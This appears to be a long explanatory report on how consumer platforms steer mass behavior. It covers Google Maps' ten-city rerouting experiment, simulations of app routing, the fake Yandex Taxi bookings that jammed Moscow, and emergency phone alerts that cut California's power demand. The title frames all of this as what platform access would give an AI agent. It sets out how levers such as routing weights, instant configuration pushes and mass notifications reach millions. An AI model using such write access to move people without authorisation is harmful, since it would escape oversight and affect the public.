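# Consumer platforms as levers on society, and what access to them would give an AI agent

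## What makes a consumer platform able to steer behavior?

A consumer platform is a service that one company runs and the public uses directly at large scale, such as a map, messaging, email or social app. Suppose two people want to reduce traffic on a crowded highway. One, a driver, posts advice to avoid it. Some followers read the post, and a few of those who were about to take the highway choose another road. The other, an engineer at the company behind a map app, makes the highway look slightly slower to the software that picks routes. Everyone who asks the app for directions past that point then gets an answer from the altered software, and the drivers who follow it take other roads without having to read or agree with any advice.

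*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month Google experiment in ten large US cities. Google Maps guided trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city whenever another route took about as long. Under 2% of observed trips got a different recommendation, and the median speed on the targeted segments rose by around 2%. These numbers are small and the purpose was benign, but Google changed traffic just by changing how its routing software weighted roads, without persuading drivers.

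The populations behind such a change are very large. The European Commission keeps a list of the biggest platforms in the EU, and in November 2026 it showed 275.6 million monthly users for Google Maps, 416.6 million for YouTube, 135.9 million for TikTok and 115.1 million for X. (The companies supply these figures themselves.)

A lever is a platform setting or channel that can change what many users see or what the platform tells them to do. Examples are the weight that routing software gives a stretch of highway when choosing routes and the tool that sends a notification to every phone with the app installed. Using a lever requires write access, which is permission to change data, settings or messages. Read access only lets someone see data, such as where traffic is heavy or which posts get clicks. A driver who posts advice has write access to just one account, while an engineer with production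 access can change the live system that serves all users.

Software can hold these permissions, just as people can. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction at each step; the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a very similar definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed criteria they could check, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* includes only products that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and had write access to a computer. Thirty products met those conditions and the index's other criteria. Write access to a computer is much less than production access at Google, and what an agent could do depends heavily on where its access falls between the two.

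### Five ways of acting on behavior

The operator of a navigation app has almost complete control over which routes it suggests. The company decides how its software weighs travel time against other factors, though drivers can ignore the suggestions. A change takes effect the next time somebody asks for directions, which is why Google could switch the altered routing on and off for whole cities from one day to the next.

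A push notification is an unrequested message that an app's operator sends to users' phones. The operator chooses the wording, recipients and timing, and delivery usually takes seconds or minutes. The user's main defense is turning notifications off beforehand.

Feed ranking, the automatic ordering of posts that decides what a user sees first, works on people who are already looking at the screen. Users have some influence through the accounts they follow and the posts they click, but the operator controls the formula. It can put a new one on its servers quickly, and users see the effect when their feed next loads. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by a Meta engineer, describes an internal tool that lets staff update settings on more than a million servers within seconds. Over 99% of Meta's services get settings from it. Thousands of employees make such changes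 in their normal work, and at peak times several sets of changes, including automated ones, go out every second.

An email provider's filter determines which messages reach the inbox and which go to the spam folder. Users can rescue a message, but only if they look for it. The filter checks every message as it arrives, so a change or fault takes effect at once. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) reports that spam checking failed at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes on a Saturday in January 2026. Affected users saw a banner saying that Gmail had not scanned their messages for spam, and some of their mail was mislabeled.

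Messages between users are an unusual case because the users write them, and on WhatsApp the operator cannot read them either, since end-to-end encryption is the default. The operator still controls how messages travel, including how many chats a person can forward a message to at once. WhatsApp was slow to change that number. According to a later update to its *More changes to forwarding* (2018), the company ran a six-month test before it limited forwarding to five chats in January 2019, and the limit applied to users on the latest versions of the app. WhatsApp later said its forwarding limits had reduced forwards worldwide by 25%. The app also has a broadcast feature, Channels, which had more than 45 million EU users by the time of the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026).

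So for most of these levers, a settings change reaches the servers in seconds, often much faster than a change to the software itself. Cloudflare, which is not a consumer platform but carries traffic for other companies' websites, handled the two differently. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), new software went first to the company's own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, with an automatic rollback if anything looked wrong, while settings changes went everywhere at once. Two faulty settings caused outages in late 2025, one lasting about two hours and ten minutes and the other affecting 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Google had a similar accident in June 2025. According to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), new code passed a careful region-by-region release because nothing triggered the faulty part. A policy change with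 blank fields then spread worldwide "within seconds" and triggered it.

Meta's system automatically tries a new setting on a few machines, compares their health with that of the rest, and blocks the change if they do worse. This trial checks for broken software, so a setting that sent people to different places or showed them different posts would probably pass if every server stayed healthy, unless somebody had included a measure of user behavior.

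### A basic estimate

How many people act differently is a separate matter from how many a change can reach. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

**people moved = reach × share who notice × change in the probability of acting**

Reach is the number of people exposed to the change, and the response rate is the share of them who act differently because of it. Suppose an operator sends 10 million people a notification suggesting that they get a flu shot this week, and 30% of them, or 3 million, notice it. Without the notification, 2% of those 3 million would have gotten the shot; with it, 3% do. That one-point increase means the notification leads 10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 30,000 more people to get the shot, a response rate of 0.3%. In total, 90,000 of the people who noticed the notification get the shot, but 60,000 of them would have done so anyway.

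If an ordinary user posts the same advice to 1,000 followers, half of them read it, and it raises each reader's probability of going by ten percentage points, then 50 more people go. The operator still persuades 600 times as many people, even though the user's post is ten times as persuasive per reader.

When a platform changes a default, the middle term is the share of people whose screens the change alters, because a driver can follow a new route without noticing that it has changed. In Google's ten cities, the change altered what drivers saw on under 2% of trips.

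*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) formally defines a closely related idea. For each action open to a platform's operator at a given moment, the definition takes the expected distance between what each participant does now and what that participant would do under the action, then averages it over all participants. Performative power is the largest of these averages (strictly, the supremum). If behavior is coded as 1 for acting and 0 for not acting, the average is the expected share of participants who switch, in either direction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic as an example, where the question is how far a platform can shift traffic by changing the predictions it publishes.

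Since the definition refers to the largest effect a platform could have, any single measured effect is only a lower bound. In Google's experiment, for example, drivers were offered alternatives with similar travel times. Routing that ignored travel time could presumably divert many more trips, at least until people stopped trusting the app. The risk of losing users limits a platform's power. In the theoretical model that Hardt and colleagues analyze, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user has the most power, and competition between two perfectly interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. Few real services are that interchangeable, but a driver who distrusts one map app can switch to another.

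The estimate also leaves out timing. Thirty thousand extra people getting flu shots are easy to absorb over a month, but not in one hour. Even ordinary actions can cause trouble when many people take them at once. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways.

People also pass effects on to others. Suppose each person who changes their behavior brings along an average of half a person more, and those people have the same effect on others. The 30,000 then become 30,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 60,000. If each person instead brings along an average of one or more others, the sum has no limit, and the spread stops only when too few people are left who would respond. A limit on forwarding messages lowers this average. Other people's responses can also offset the original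 change. When some drivers leave a highway, traffic speeds up, and the faster road draws other drivers back.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A randomized trial assigns users by lot to the changed or the unchanged version, so that the two groups differ, on average, in nothing else. No method is better for finding out whether a notification gets its recipients to act. Trials are less reliable when users affect one another. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 studies, stresses that the treated group's choices still affect the untreated group. If half the drivers in a city get routes that avoid the highway, the other half enjoy an emptier highway, and a comparison between the halves misses that benefit. A trial also requires access to the platform's users and software. Operators run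 such trials all the time, but outsiders see few of the results.

A switchback experiment turns a change on and off for a whole city or system in alternating periods and compares the periods. Because everybody is under the same rule at the same time, the comparison includes users' effects on one another. However, the results are less certain. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) recommends the design for shared networks but notes that analysts typically end up treating each period as one data point, however much activity it contains. Google's experiment may have covered an enormous number of trips, but six months of alternating days yield only about 180 on-or-off assignments per city. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) names the resulting large variance as a main challenge of the method, and *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) likewise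 warns against judging an experiment's power by its number of observations.

A second weakness of switchbacks is that the effects of one setting can carry over into the next period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyzes systems in which this carryover fades exponentially. With the standard design, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, instead of the square root that is possible without carryover. Halving the error therefore takes an experiment eight times as long instead of four. Discarding data from the start of each period, known as a burn-in, makes the error shrink almost as fast as it could without carryover.

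In a natural experiment, the researcher compares groups that were split by something outside the researcher's control, such as an outage, a new law or a software quirk. The closer the split is to random, the more reliable the result. Hardt and colleagues suggest looking for sharp breaks in how platforms display content. If two items have almost the same score but one lands in a higher slot, the extra attention it gets is probably due to the slot. If the groups already differed in some way related to the outcome, the comparison can be badly misleading, even with a large sample.

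Simulations can estimate a platform's effects without experimenting on the public. Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, modeled traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users save 6.5% of their travel time on average, or 12.5% among those for whom it found a different route. Most of the team worked at Google, and the traffic data came from the Covid-19 pandemic. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), which simulates three cities with routes from four navigation services, describes the research on the subject as "fragmented and contradictory". A strength of simulations is that anyone can rerun them under other assumptions. But the results depend mostly on those assumptions, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, and a model is poor at revealing effects that its builders did not expect.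 Simulated percentages therefore deserve much less confidence than measured ones.

An incident report that has the cause right is good evidence that something can happen, but it is almost useless for estimating how large the effect usually is. Leonia shows that navigation apps can congest a small town. It doesn't show how many other detours the apps suggested that year without causing congestion, because uneventful detours don't make the news. Aviation incident reports have the same limitation. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds a voluntary reporting system that dates from 1976. It recommends using the reports to spot hazards but advises against using them to establish distributions or trends.

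Collections of AI incidents are weaker still. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines one that draws almost exclusively on English-language media. The number of reports attached to an incident in that collection can depend on when a single volunteer ran out of time. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three reasons a raw count could rise: people report more readily, a system is used more widely, or a given amount of use does harm more often. To estimate a typical effect, rather than just the effect in Leonia, a researcher would need all the detours that the apps recommended, including the uneventful ones, and the traffic on each street before and after. The operators are best placed to have the list of detours.

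## How far can a navigation or ride-hailing app redirect traffic?

The best evidence on this question is Google's ten-city experiment, because the app's operator ran it on real roads. "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions" reported the full results in *Nature Cities* in June 2026, and Arora and Kreidieh summarized them in July.

### The ten-city experiment

Routing software treats a city as a network of short road segments and gives each one a score, based mostly on how long it takes to drive. It recommends the route with the lowest total score. Google's researchers picked roughly 100 segments per city with a history of bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic, and raised their scores in the software.

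In a hypothetical case, the highway takes 20 minutes, a parallel road takes 21, and the software adds a two-minute penalty to the highway. It then compares 22 minutes with 21 and recommends the parallel road. If the parallel road takes 30 minutes, the software still recommends the highway. The altered software also favored alternatives made up of similar kinds of road, which presumably kept most highway traffic off residential streets.

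Google switched these penalties on and off on alternating days for six months, and they applied to every trip in the city that would have crossed a targeted segment. An SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) reports that the data came from weekdays. That is about 130 days per city, or about 65 with the penalties on and 65 with them off. To get more out of so few days, the team used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect for each city and hour separately but pulls every estimate toward the overall pattern. The estimates for a city with noisy data therefore also draw on data from the other cities.

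Median speed rose by around 2% on the targeted segments. Across all affected segments, including those that took the extra traffic, it rose by around 0.35%, or 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. On a 20-minute drive, 0.35% is about four seconds. The effect varied a lot between cities and was largest where the researchers targeted highways. In Los Angeles, speeds on the targeted highways rose by about 4.6%, according to SFGate. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many other roads, mostly around the edge of the region, and each took a small increase.

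The environmental benefit was small. Arora and Kreidieh mention potential savings of thousands of tons of CO2 equivalent per city per year, while SFGate reports about 1,000 metric tons, roughly what 200 vehicles emit, in cities with millions of cars.

The researchers deliberately kept the change small. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author at UC Berkeley, told SFGate that if such rerouting were too successful, more people would start driving and the roads would fill up again, which is known as induced demand. "We only operated at the margin," he said. The experiment could hardly have detected induced demand, because a highway that is faster only every other day gives commuters little reason to change their habits. A permanent version might therefore lose some of its benefit over the following months.

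It is unclear whether anyone outside Google knew about the experiment while it was running. Arora and Kreidieh do not mention consent or any agreement with the cities. Google declined to comment when SFGate asked whether it had informed city authorities or the rerouted drivers. Smith (2026) turned the issue into a public complaint in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, published on the conservative site RedState.

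Map apps change their routing all the time without asking drivers, and the alternatives Google gave them had similar travel times, so most drivers probably lost very little. But people who ask a map app for directions generally expect the best route for themselves, and on treatment days some of them got a route that Google had chosen partly for other people's benefit. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* says that large road experiments would require explicit consent from drivers and city-level coordination. Google was technically able to reroute drivers without either, because it only had to change its own software.

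### Why diverting a few cars can help the rest

Traffic engineers often estimate delays with a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in the 1960s:

**t = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (v/c)⁴)**

Here t is the travel time on a road, t₀ is the travel time when the road is empty, v is the number of vehicles per hour and c is the road's capacity. Because of the fourth power, extra cars add very little travel time on a quiet road but a lot on a full one.

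Suppose a highway takes ten minutes to drive when empty, has a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour and carries 2,200. The formula gives a trip of 12.20 minutes. If 2% of the vehicles leave, 2,156 remain and the trip takes 12.03 minutes, about 1.4% less. On the same highway carrying only 1,000 vehicles an hour, a 2% cut would shorten the trip by less than 0.1%, so it made sense for Google to target bottlenecks.

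Suppose the 44 diverted vehicles use a parallel road that takes 12 minutes to drive when empty, has the same capacity as the highway and already carries 1,000 vehicles. Travel time on that road rises from 12.11 to 12.13 minutes. Each driver who stays on the highway saves about ten seconds, and each driver who was already on the parallel road loses just over one second. Each diverted driver's trip is about four seconds shorter than before, but it would have been about ten seconds shorter if they had stayed on the highway while the others left.

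If drivers only wanted their own fastest route, about 19 vehicles would switch before the two roads took equally long. The other 25 lose a little time by switching, but they save time for everyone still on the highway. No driver has a reason to do this alone, but an app that many people follow can arrange it. The idea is much older than Google's experiment. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated a central routing system that gave varying weight to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save drivers significant time collectively.

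The example illustrates the mechanism but does not reproduce Google's result. Its 2% is a share of the traffic on one road, whereas Google's under 2% is a share of all observed trips, so the cut on any targeted segment may have been much larger or smaller. The formula is also crude for roads above capacity, where traffic forms queues that can block the junctions behind them. Still, the example is consistent with what Michael Manville, a UCLA urban planning professor who had no part in the experiment, told SFGate. He said that when a clogged road is on the verge of a long delay, rerouting a few vehicles has a "not gigantic but noticeable result".

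### Simulations of heavier use

Researchers can simulate what would happen if everyone followed an app or if nobody did, experiments that no company is likely to try in a real city. The simulated results vary widely.

The Salt Lake City simulation by Arora and colleagues estimated that Google Maps reduces its users' travel time by an average of 6.5% compared with not having the app. Google's ten-city experiment compares two versions of the app, so the two results don't conflict. The simulation covers 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on one day in December 2020, and its average includes users whose route stayed the same but excludes the rest of the city's traffic. Simulated trip times were typically off by 17% outside the peak and 25% during it. These errors are several times larger than the saving, although some should cancel out because the simulation compares two runs of the same model. The true saving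 could also be higher, since some drivers in the "no app" scenario were probably already following an app's route.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* varies the share of drivers who follow an app in Florence, Milan and Rome from 0% to 100%. When all drivers follow an app, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses during the morning peak falls by about 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome, depending on the app. Traffic moves toward highways and main roads, which make up about 6% of the network. In Florence, their share of emissions doubles from 18% to 36%.

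In heavy traffic, total emissions fall at first as more drivers follow an app, but the effect at higher adoption depends on the city. In Milan, routes from Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19–22% when all drivers followed them, but in Rome, four of the six routing services eventually increased emissions, by as much as 9%. Even a TomTom option designed to save fuel showed the same general pattern, because a route that saves fuel for one driver may not do so if thousands of others take it too.

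*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane, 2022) modeled a full day of traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 19 million trips. Vehicles could reroute mid-trip if that would save more than two minutes and more than a fifth of the remaining travel time. Even when every vehicle had this option, only about 2% of trips used it. Those trips became 16 minutes shorter on average, and total delay across the region fell.

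Part of this improvement came from moving traffic onto local streets. About 7,000 kilometers of them got more traffic in the morning peak, although three quarters of that length received fewer than six extra vehicles. Most of the serious harm occurred on 110 kilometers of local streets that became newly congested. Extra traffic on local roads caused the most trouble in San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, Oakland and Fremont.

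Apps push traffic onto main roads in the Italian simulation and off them in the Californian one. The most likely explanation is that the researchers made different assumptions about drivers without an app. In the Californian simulation, Chan and colleagues had these drivers take the route that would be fastest on empty roads, which overloads the highways from the start. The Italian model makes their choices imperfect by multiplying the travel time of each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5 before finding their fastest route, so they are already spread across the city. (The results were similar with maximums of 3 and 7.) The Italian team also asked the apps for routes under typical traffic conditions, while the Californian vehicles reacted to jams as they formed. Real drivers without an app have habits and know roughly where the jams are, which neither model captures well.

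The simulations also differ on how much app use is best. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), which treats congestion like a disease that spreads from road to road, finds that traffic improves when 30–60% of users follow live routing. In the Bay Area model, delay keeps falling up to 100%, though more slowly after about 70%. Each additional user seems to bring less benefit once most drivers have an app. Whether further growth makes traffic worse probably depends on the city.

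Google's experiment needed far fewer assumptions than the simulation by Chan and colleagues, who had every vehicle follow each new route immediately and left out the detailed timing of traffic lights. Google measured speeds on real roads, so its results already include the effects of drivers who ignore the app or don't use Google Maps at all. But the experiment tested only one small change, so the evidence on much larger changes comes from simulations and accidents.

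### Cut-through traffic

Arora and Kreidieh note that traffic on the outlying roads still moved faster on average, even where those roads took on more vehicles. That helps drivers, but a street with free-flowing traffic can still become noisier and more dangerous for its residents.

Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* summarizes an article by Jane Macfarlane, who co-wrote the Bay Area simulation study, on how a modest increase in traffic can cause trouble. Where only the smaller road at a crossing has stop signs, its drivers wait for a gap in the traffic on the larger road. If an app sends more cars down the larger road, gaps become rare and the line at the stop sign can back up into neighboring streets. The drivers who caused the problem may not notice it, because they have the right of way. City engineers planned such crossings around local population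 density, and the app companies do not share their traffic data with the engineers.

Leonia, the New Jersey town where residents could not get out of their driveways, responded by closing many streets to through traffic at commuting times, with heavy fines for nonresidents. Neighboring towns did the same. Local businesses then lost customers who could no longer drive through at those hours.

City and national traffic statistics suggest that navigation apps move drivers onto minor roads, but they are weak evidence. The urban affairs publication City Monitor reports that traffic on London's motorways and main roads barely grew between 2009 and 2019, from 12.1 to 12.3 billion vehicle miles a year, while traffic on minor roads rose by 58%, from 6.6 to 10.4 billion. Across the UK, traffic grew by about 10% on major roads and by more than a quarter on minor ones. Navigation apps spread during the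 same decade, but so did ride-hailing and home delivery, which also bring vehicles onto residential streets. Some drivers would also have switched to minor roads without apps because the main roads were already full.

A comparison of drivers in Los Angeles found that more than 70% of those without navigation apps spent under four minutes of each hour on local roads, while about 75% of those with apps spent longer. City Monitor reports that Bayen's team at Berkeley, years before he co-authored Google's experiment, identified the apps as the root cause of the extra traffic on minor roads. This comparison alone doesn't establish that, because people turn on an app when they expect a jam or don't know the way, and such trips might involve more local roads anyway. A trial that assigned drivers to use an app or not would settle whether the apps are the cause. So would the companies' own route records,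 but they have released few of them.

If apps do move traffic onto small streets, more people could be injured. In the UK, per vehicle mile, pedestrians are 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured on minor roads than on major ones, and 66% more likely to suffer lesser injuries. These are averages over all traffic, so the risk from an extra car cutting through may be higher or lower.

### False closures, jams and bookings

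In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and directed drivers onto a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the traffic paralyzed three villages in Perthshire for a whole weekend and that some residents could not leave home. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) also describes days of major traffic problems and blames a software glitch.

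This accident was much more disruptive than Google's experiment because a closure sends everyone to the next best route, however bad it is, while a small penalty diverts only drivers who have a good alternative. Controls on live routing changes would therefore have to cover closures as well as the weights of open roads. The Scottish case is weak evidence about how many drivers follow an app's directions, though, because even a small fraction of the A9's traffic could fill a single-track road.

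Smaller errors are probably common. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault in October 2026 that left users' reports of crashes and other hazards on the map for hours or days. Normally a report expires if no other driver confirms it. The fault seemed limited to certain areas, such as Chicago. The evidence consists of user complaints and doesn't show whether anyone drove differently.

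People have also created false signals on purpose. In 2020 an artist in Germany used 99 smartphones to make Google Maps show a traffic jam that did not exist. This showed that an outsider without special access could change what the app displayed to other drivers, at least on one street, but it did not establish that many of them turned away. Some Americans living on shortcuts have reported false accidents in the navigation app Waze to keep through traffic out. City Monitor reports that this worked, while Techdirt says only that residents tried it, in about 2014, before some neighborhoods turned to speed bumps.

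The clearest deliberate case is an attack on Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service. One Thursday morning in September 2022, attackers placed false bookings that sent drivers to the same address in western Moscow. The resulting jam lasted more than two hours, according to Forbes. The company confirmed the attack and said there were dozens of fake orders, while press reports put the number of drivers in the hundreds. Holroyd, in *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow*, reports that the company promised to settle compensation for drivers who were stuck for at least 40 minutes. The hacktivist group Anonymous claimed responsibility.

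Even if the press numbers are right, the bookings reached very few drivers compared with the audience of a map app. But almost every driver who accepts a booking goes to the pickup point, because that is how drivers earn fares, so the response rate was probably close to 100%. The cars also converged on one place at about the same time. A hundred cars in single file, at seven meters each, form a line 700 meters long, which is enough to block a city street. The same hundred trips would have made no visible difference if they had been spread across Moscow over a day.

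Yandex said afterward that it had improved its system for detecting such attacks. How long such a disruption lasts seems to depend mainly on how soon the operator notices and removes the false information. The disruption in Moscow ended within hours, while the one in the Perthshire villages lasted all weekend, even though it wasn't caused by an attack.

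## How quickly do people act on a message sent to every phone?

The false bookings in Moscow reached hundreds of drivers at most. A message to every phone in a region reaches millions of people almost at once, and some of them seem to act on it within five minutes. The best evidence comes from an official warning in California. US authorities send such warnings as wireless emergency alerts, which cell towers broadcast to every compatible phone in range. The alert makes the phone sound a loud noise, and people don't need an app or a subscription to receive it. An ordinary push notification lacks that noise and the government's authority, so the same request from an app would probably have led fewer people to act.

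### California, September 6, 2022

California was a week into a severe heat wave. At 9 a.m. the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, told Governor Gavin Newsom to expect record demand and significant shortfalls, according to Energy Central's *How Did CAISO Survive The 6 Sept Heatwave?*. The Public Advocates Office's *Preliminary Analysis of California's Resiliency During the September 2022 Heat Wave* (2022) reconstructs the afternoon. At 4 p.m. the operator began calling on demand-response programs, whose members agree to cut their electricity use when asked, usually for money. Demand still set a record just before 5 p.m. (The operator's published data put the peak at 51,426 megawatts, while *September 2022 Western Heat Event*, by its president, Mainzer (2022), gives 52,061.) At 5:17, with solar output about to fall as the sun set, the operator declared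 its highest level of emergency, the last step before rolling blackouts.

At 5:45 Newsom authorized an alert asking people to turn off or reduce nonessential power until 9 p.m., if their health allowed it. The alert went out at 5:48, according to Bloomberg's *A Text Alert May Have Saved California From Power Blackouts* (2022), and demand fell by 1,200 megawatts (MW) between 5:50 and 5:55. At 8 p.m. the operator lowered the emergency level without having ordered any blackouts.

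In the Los Angeles Times' *A text asked millions of Californians to save energy*, Mainzer compared the grid's reserves to a car's tank, saying, "We were down to the last gallon there." The Public Advocates Office found that reserves averaged 9.7% of demand during the emergency but fell to 6.2%, just above the required 6%.

It is unclear how many phones received the alert. Newsom said 27 million, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *How a phone alert might have saved California's power grid*, but a spokesman for the state's emergency office told the Los Angeles Times that 27 million was the number of people living in the targeted counties.

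Published figures for the drop in demand also differ, mostly because they cover different periods. Two more figures come from *California consumers respond to appeals for electricity conservation during heat wave* (2022), by the US government's energy statistics agency (EIA), and a caption in RTO Insider's *CAISO Reports on Summer Heat Wave Performance*.

| Reported drop | Time window | What it measures | Source |
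|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 MW | 5:50 to 5:55 p.m. | Fall in actual demand | Bloomberg, from the operator's data |
| Over 2,100 MW | Within 5 minutes of the alert | Gap between demand and the hour-ahead forecast | EIA |
| About 2,000 MW | 20 to 30 minutes | Fall in demand, as estimated the next day | Mainzer, in the Los Angeles Times |
| 2,385 MW | 20 minutes | Fall in demand | RTO Insider, crediting the operator |
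| About 2,600 MW | 45 minutes | Reduction in usage | Newsom, on Fox 11 Los Angeles |

Together, the figures for actual demand show that it fell steeply in the first few minutes and more slowly afterward. The EIA's number measures how far demand was below a forecast, which could explain why it looks too large for a five-minute fall. If demand was already 900 MW below the forecast when the alert went out, a further fall of 1,200 MW would produce a gap of 2,100 MW. Mainzer's figure is somewhat lower than the 2,385 MW in the caption, probably because he gave a round number soon after the event.

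A fall of 1,200 MW is about 2.3% of the record demand, and 2,385 MW is about 4.6%. The Public Advocates Office equates 2,000 MW with more than 500,000 air conditioners running at full power. The targeted counties have 27 million people, or about nine million households at three people each, so demand would have fallen by 2,000 MW if about one household in 18 had turned off its air conditioner. The response was presumably more spread out, with some people just switching off a few lights.

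### Did the alert cause the drop?

Demand usually falls in the evening anyway, so the longer the window, the more of the drop would have happened without the alert. The 45-minute figure is therefore the least reliable measure of the alert's effect. The normal decline over five minutes should be much smaller.

Some cities also cut off customers by mistake. At 5:53 p.m. a power agency in Northern California misread the emergency declaration as an order and told six cities to cut 46 MW. Bloomberg mentions such shutdowns as a possible contributor to the 1,200 MW fall in demand, but 46 MW is less than 4% of it.

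Demand response is harder to rule out. The three largest utilities expected about 2,000 MW from their programs at peak load, the same size as the drop that officials credited to the alert. Programs that had been running steadily since 4 p.m. can't explain a sudden fall at 5:50. But demand can jump when one round of cuts ends and drop when another begins, and the Public Advocates Office attributes part of the afternoon's record to such a rebound. In the statewide total, a new round starting at about 5:50 would look like a response to the alert. The programs' minute-by-minute records would help to separate the two.

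The operator's later estimate was also lower than the reduction Mainzer had credited to the alert alone. In *September Heatwave Analysis* (2022), a presentation, the operator's director of market analysis, Bautista Alderete, says that demand response and conservation together may have reduced demand by up to 1,500 MW. Utility Dive cites a figure of about 1,510 MW from the operator's full report. The presentation doesn't show how the operator reached its estimate, so it may use a different baseline from Mainzer's.

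To measure the alert's effect, researchers need to estimate what demand would have been that evening without it. *Residential electricity demand on CAISO Flex Alert days* notes that demand without an alert is never observed on a day when one is sent, and that the few earlier studies of California's conservation appeals had inconsistent results. The next evening is an imperfect comparison because people may still have been saving power in response to the previous day's alert, although it was also very hot and demand response ran for almost exactly the same hours.

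A comparison between counties would probably be better. Officials sent the alert to about two dozen counties, chosen for their heat, population density and use of air conditioning. San Francisco, which didn't get it, is a poor comparison because most people there have no air conditioning. The list in the Los Angeles Times also omits San Bernardino County, which is hot and borders Los Angeles County. Researchers could compare electricity-meter readings, taken every few minutes, from similar homes on both sides of that border, leaving out homes in demand-response programs. If use fell at 5:50 only on the Los Angeles side, the alert would be the obvious explanation. Some people in San Bernardino County would have received the alert anyway or heard about it from friends, so this method would tend to underestimate the effect.

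A similar event in Canada makes the causal claim more plausible. On January 13, 2024, during extreme cold, Alberta sent an emergency alert asking residents to use electricity only for essentials. AESO (2024), the province's grid operator, reported that demand fell by 100 MW almost immediately and by 200 MW within minutes. Its later presentation, *January 2024 Winter Weather Event* (2024), reports a fall of 170 MW in the first three minutes and a further 100 MW in ten. Total demand was about 12,000 MW, according to LiveWire Calgary's *Big drop in Alberta power demand after Saturday emergency alert* (2024), so demand fell by about 1.4% in the first three minutes.

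Neither case included a control group, and both operators had reason to credit the public. Still, in two places with opposite weather, demand fell by a percent or two within minutes of an alert. The alert was very likely the main cause of California's sudden drop, but how much it contributed to the later decline is uncertain.

### Appeals and automated thermostats

California also issues Flex Alerts, which ask people to save electricity on evenings when power supply is tight. The grid operator posts them online and sends them only to people who have signed up. During the 2022 heat wave it issued one every day for ten days, and the phone alert arrived on the seventh. *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies* (Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani, 2025) used this sequence to compare Flex Alerts, the phone alert and automation.

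The study used data that owners of Ecobee smart thermostats had agreed to share. The sample included 5,180 Californian households outside demand-response programs, 3,274 inside them and 3,706 households in four neighboring states. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the neighboring states from the change in California. Any effect of heat or time of day that is the same in both groups cancels out.

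The ordinary appeals had very little effect. Over the first six days, households outside the programs raised their thermostats by an average of 0.04°F during the evening peak, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. The response faded by the third day. A holiday weekend also began that day, when more people were at home and wanted to stay cool, so boredom with the appeals may not be the only reason.

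After the phone alert, households raised their thermostats by an average of 0.3°F. Few made a large change. About 3% raised their thermostats above 78°F because of the appeals, compared with 0.7% before the alert. The response did not fade over the remaining days.

Automation had a much larger effect per household. In a demand-response event, the program raises the thermostat setting remotely, and the household can reverse the change. These events added about 0.36°F to the response before the phone alert and 1.07°F after it. A major reason was that fewer people overrode the automatic setting once warned of a blackout.

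Members of such programs still contributed only around a tenth of the total savings, because only about 505,000 households belonged to them. Anderson and colleagues calculated the total from how long air conditioners ran. Running an air conditioner two minutes less per hour saves an average of 0.084 kilowatts per household, or about 820 MW across California's roughly 9.75 million air-conditioned households. That is close to the maximum they calculated for the ordinary appeals, compared with just over 1,300 MW after the phone alert.

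Anderson and colleagues calculated that larger figure from hourly averages and combined the evenings of September 6 to 9, so it doesn't measure the sudden drop on September 6. The biggest savings came between 5 and 6 p.m., but on September 6 the alert went out only 12 minutes before that hour ended. They also assumed the alert reached every phone in the state. Some counties did not get it, so their estimate probably understates its effect.

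The evidence on electricity use is weaker than the evidence on thermostat settings. Averaged over the whole evening peak, the fall in running time among households outside the programs was statistically insignificant both before and after the alert. Thermostat settings stayed about 0.4°F higher for almost two weeks after the emergency, apparently because some people forgot to change them back, while indoor temperatures and running times returned to normal. Thermostat data cover only cooling, so the study misses anyone who turned off lights or a dryer.

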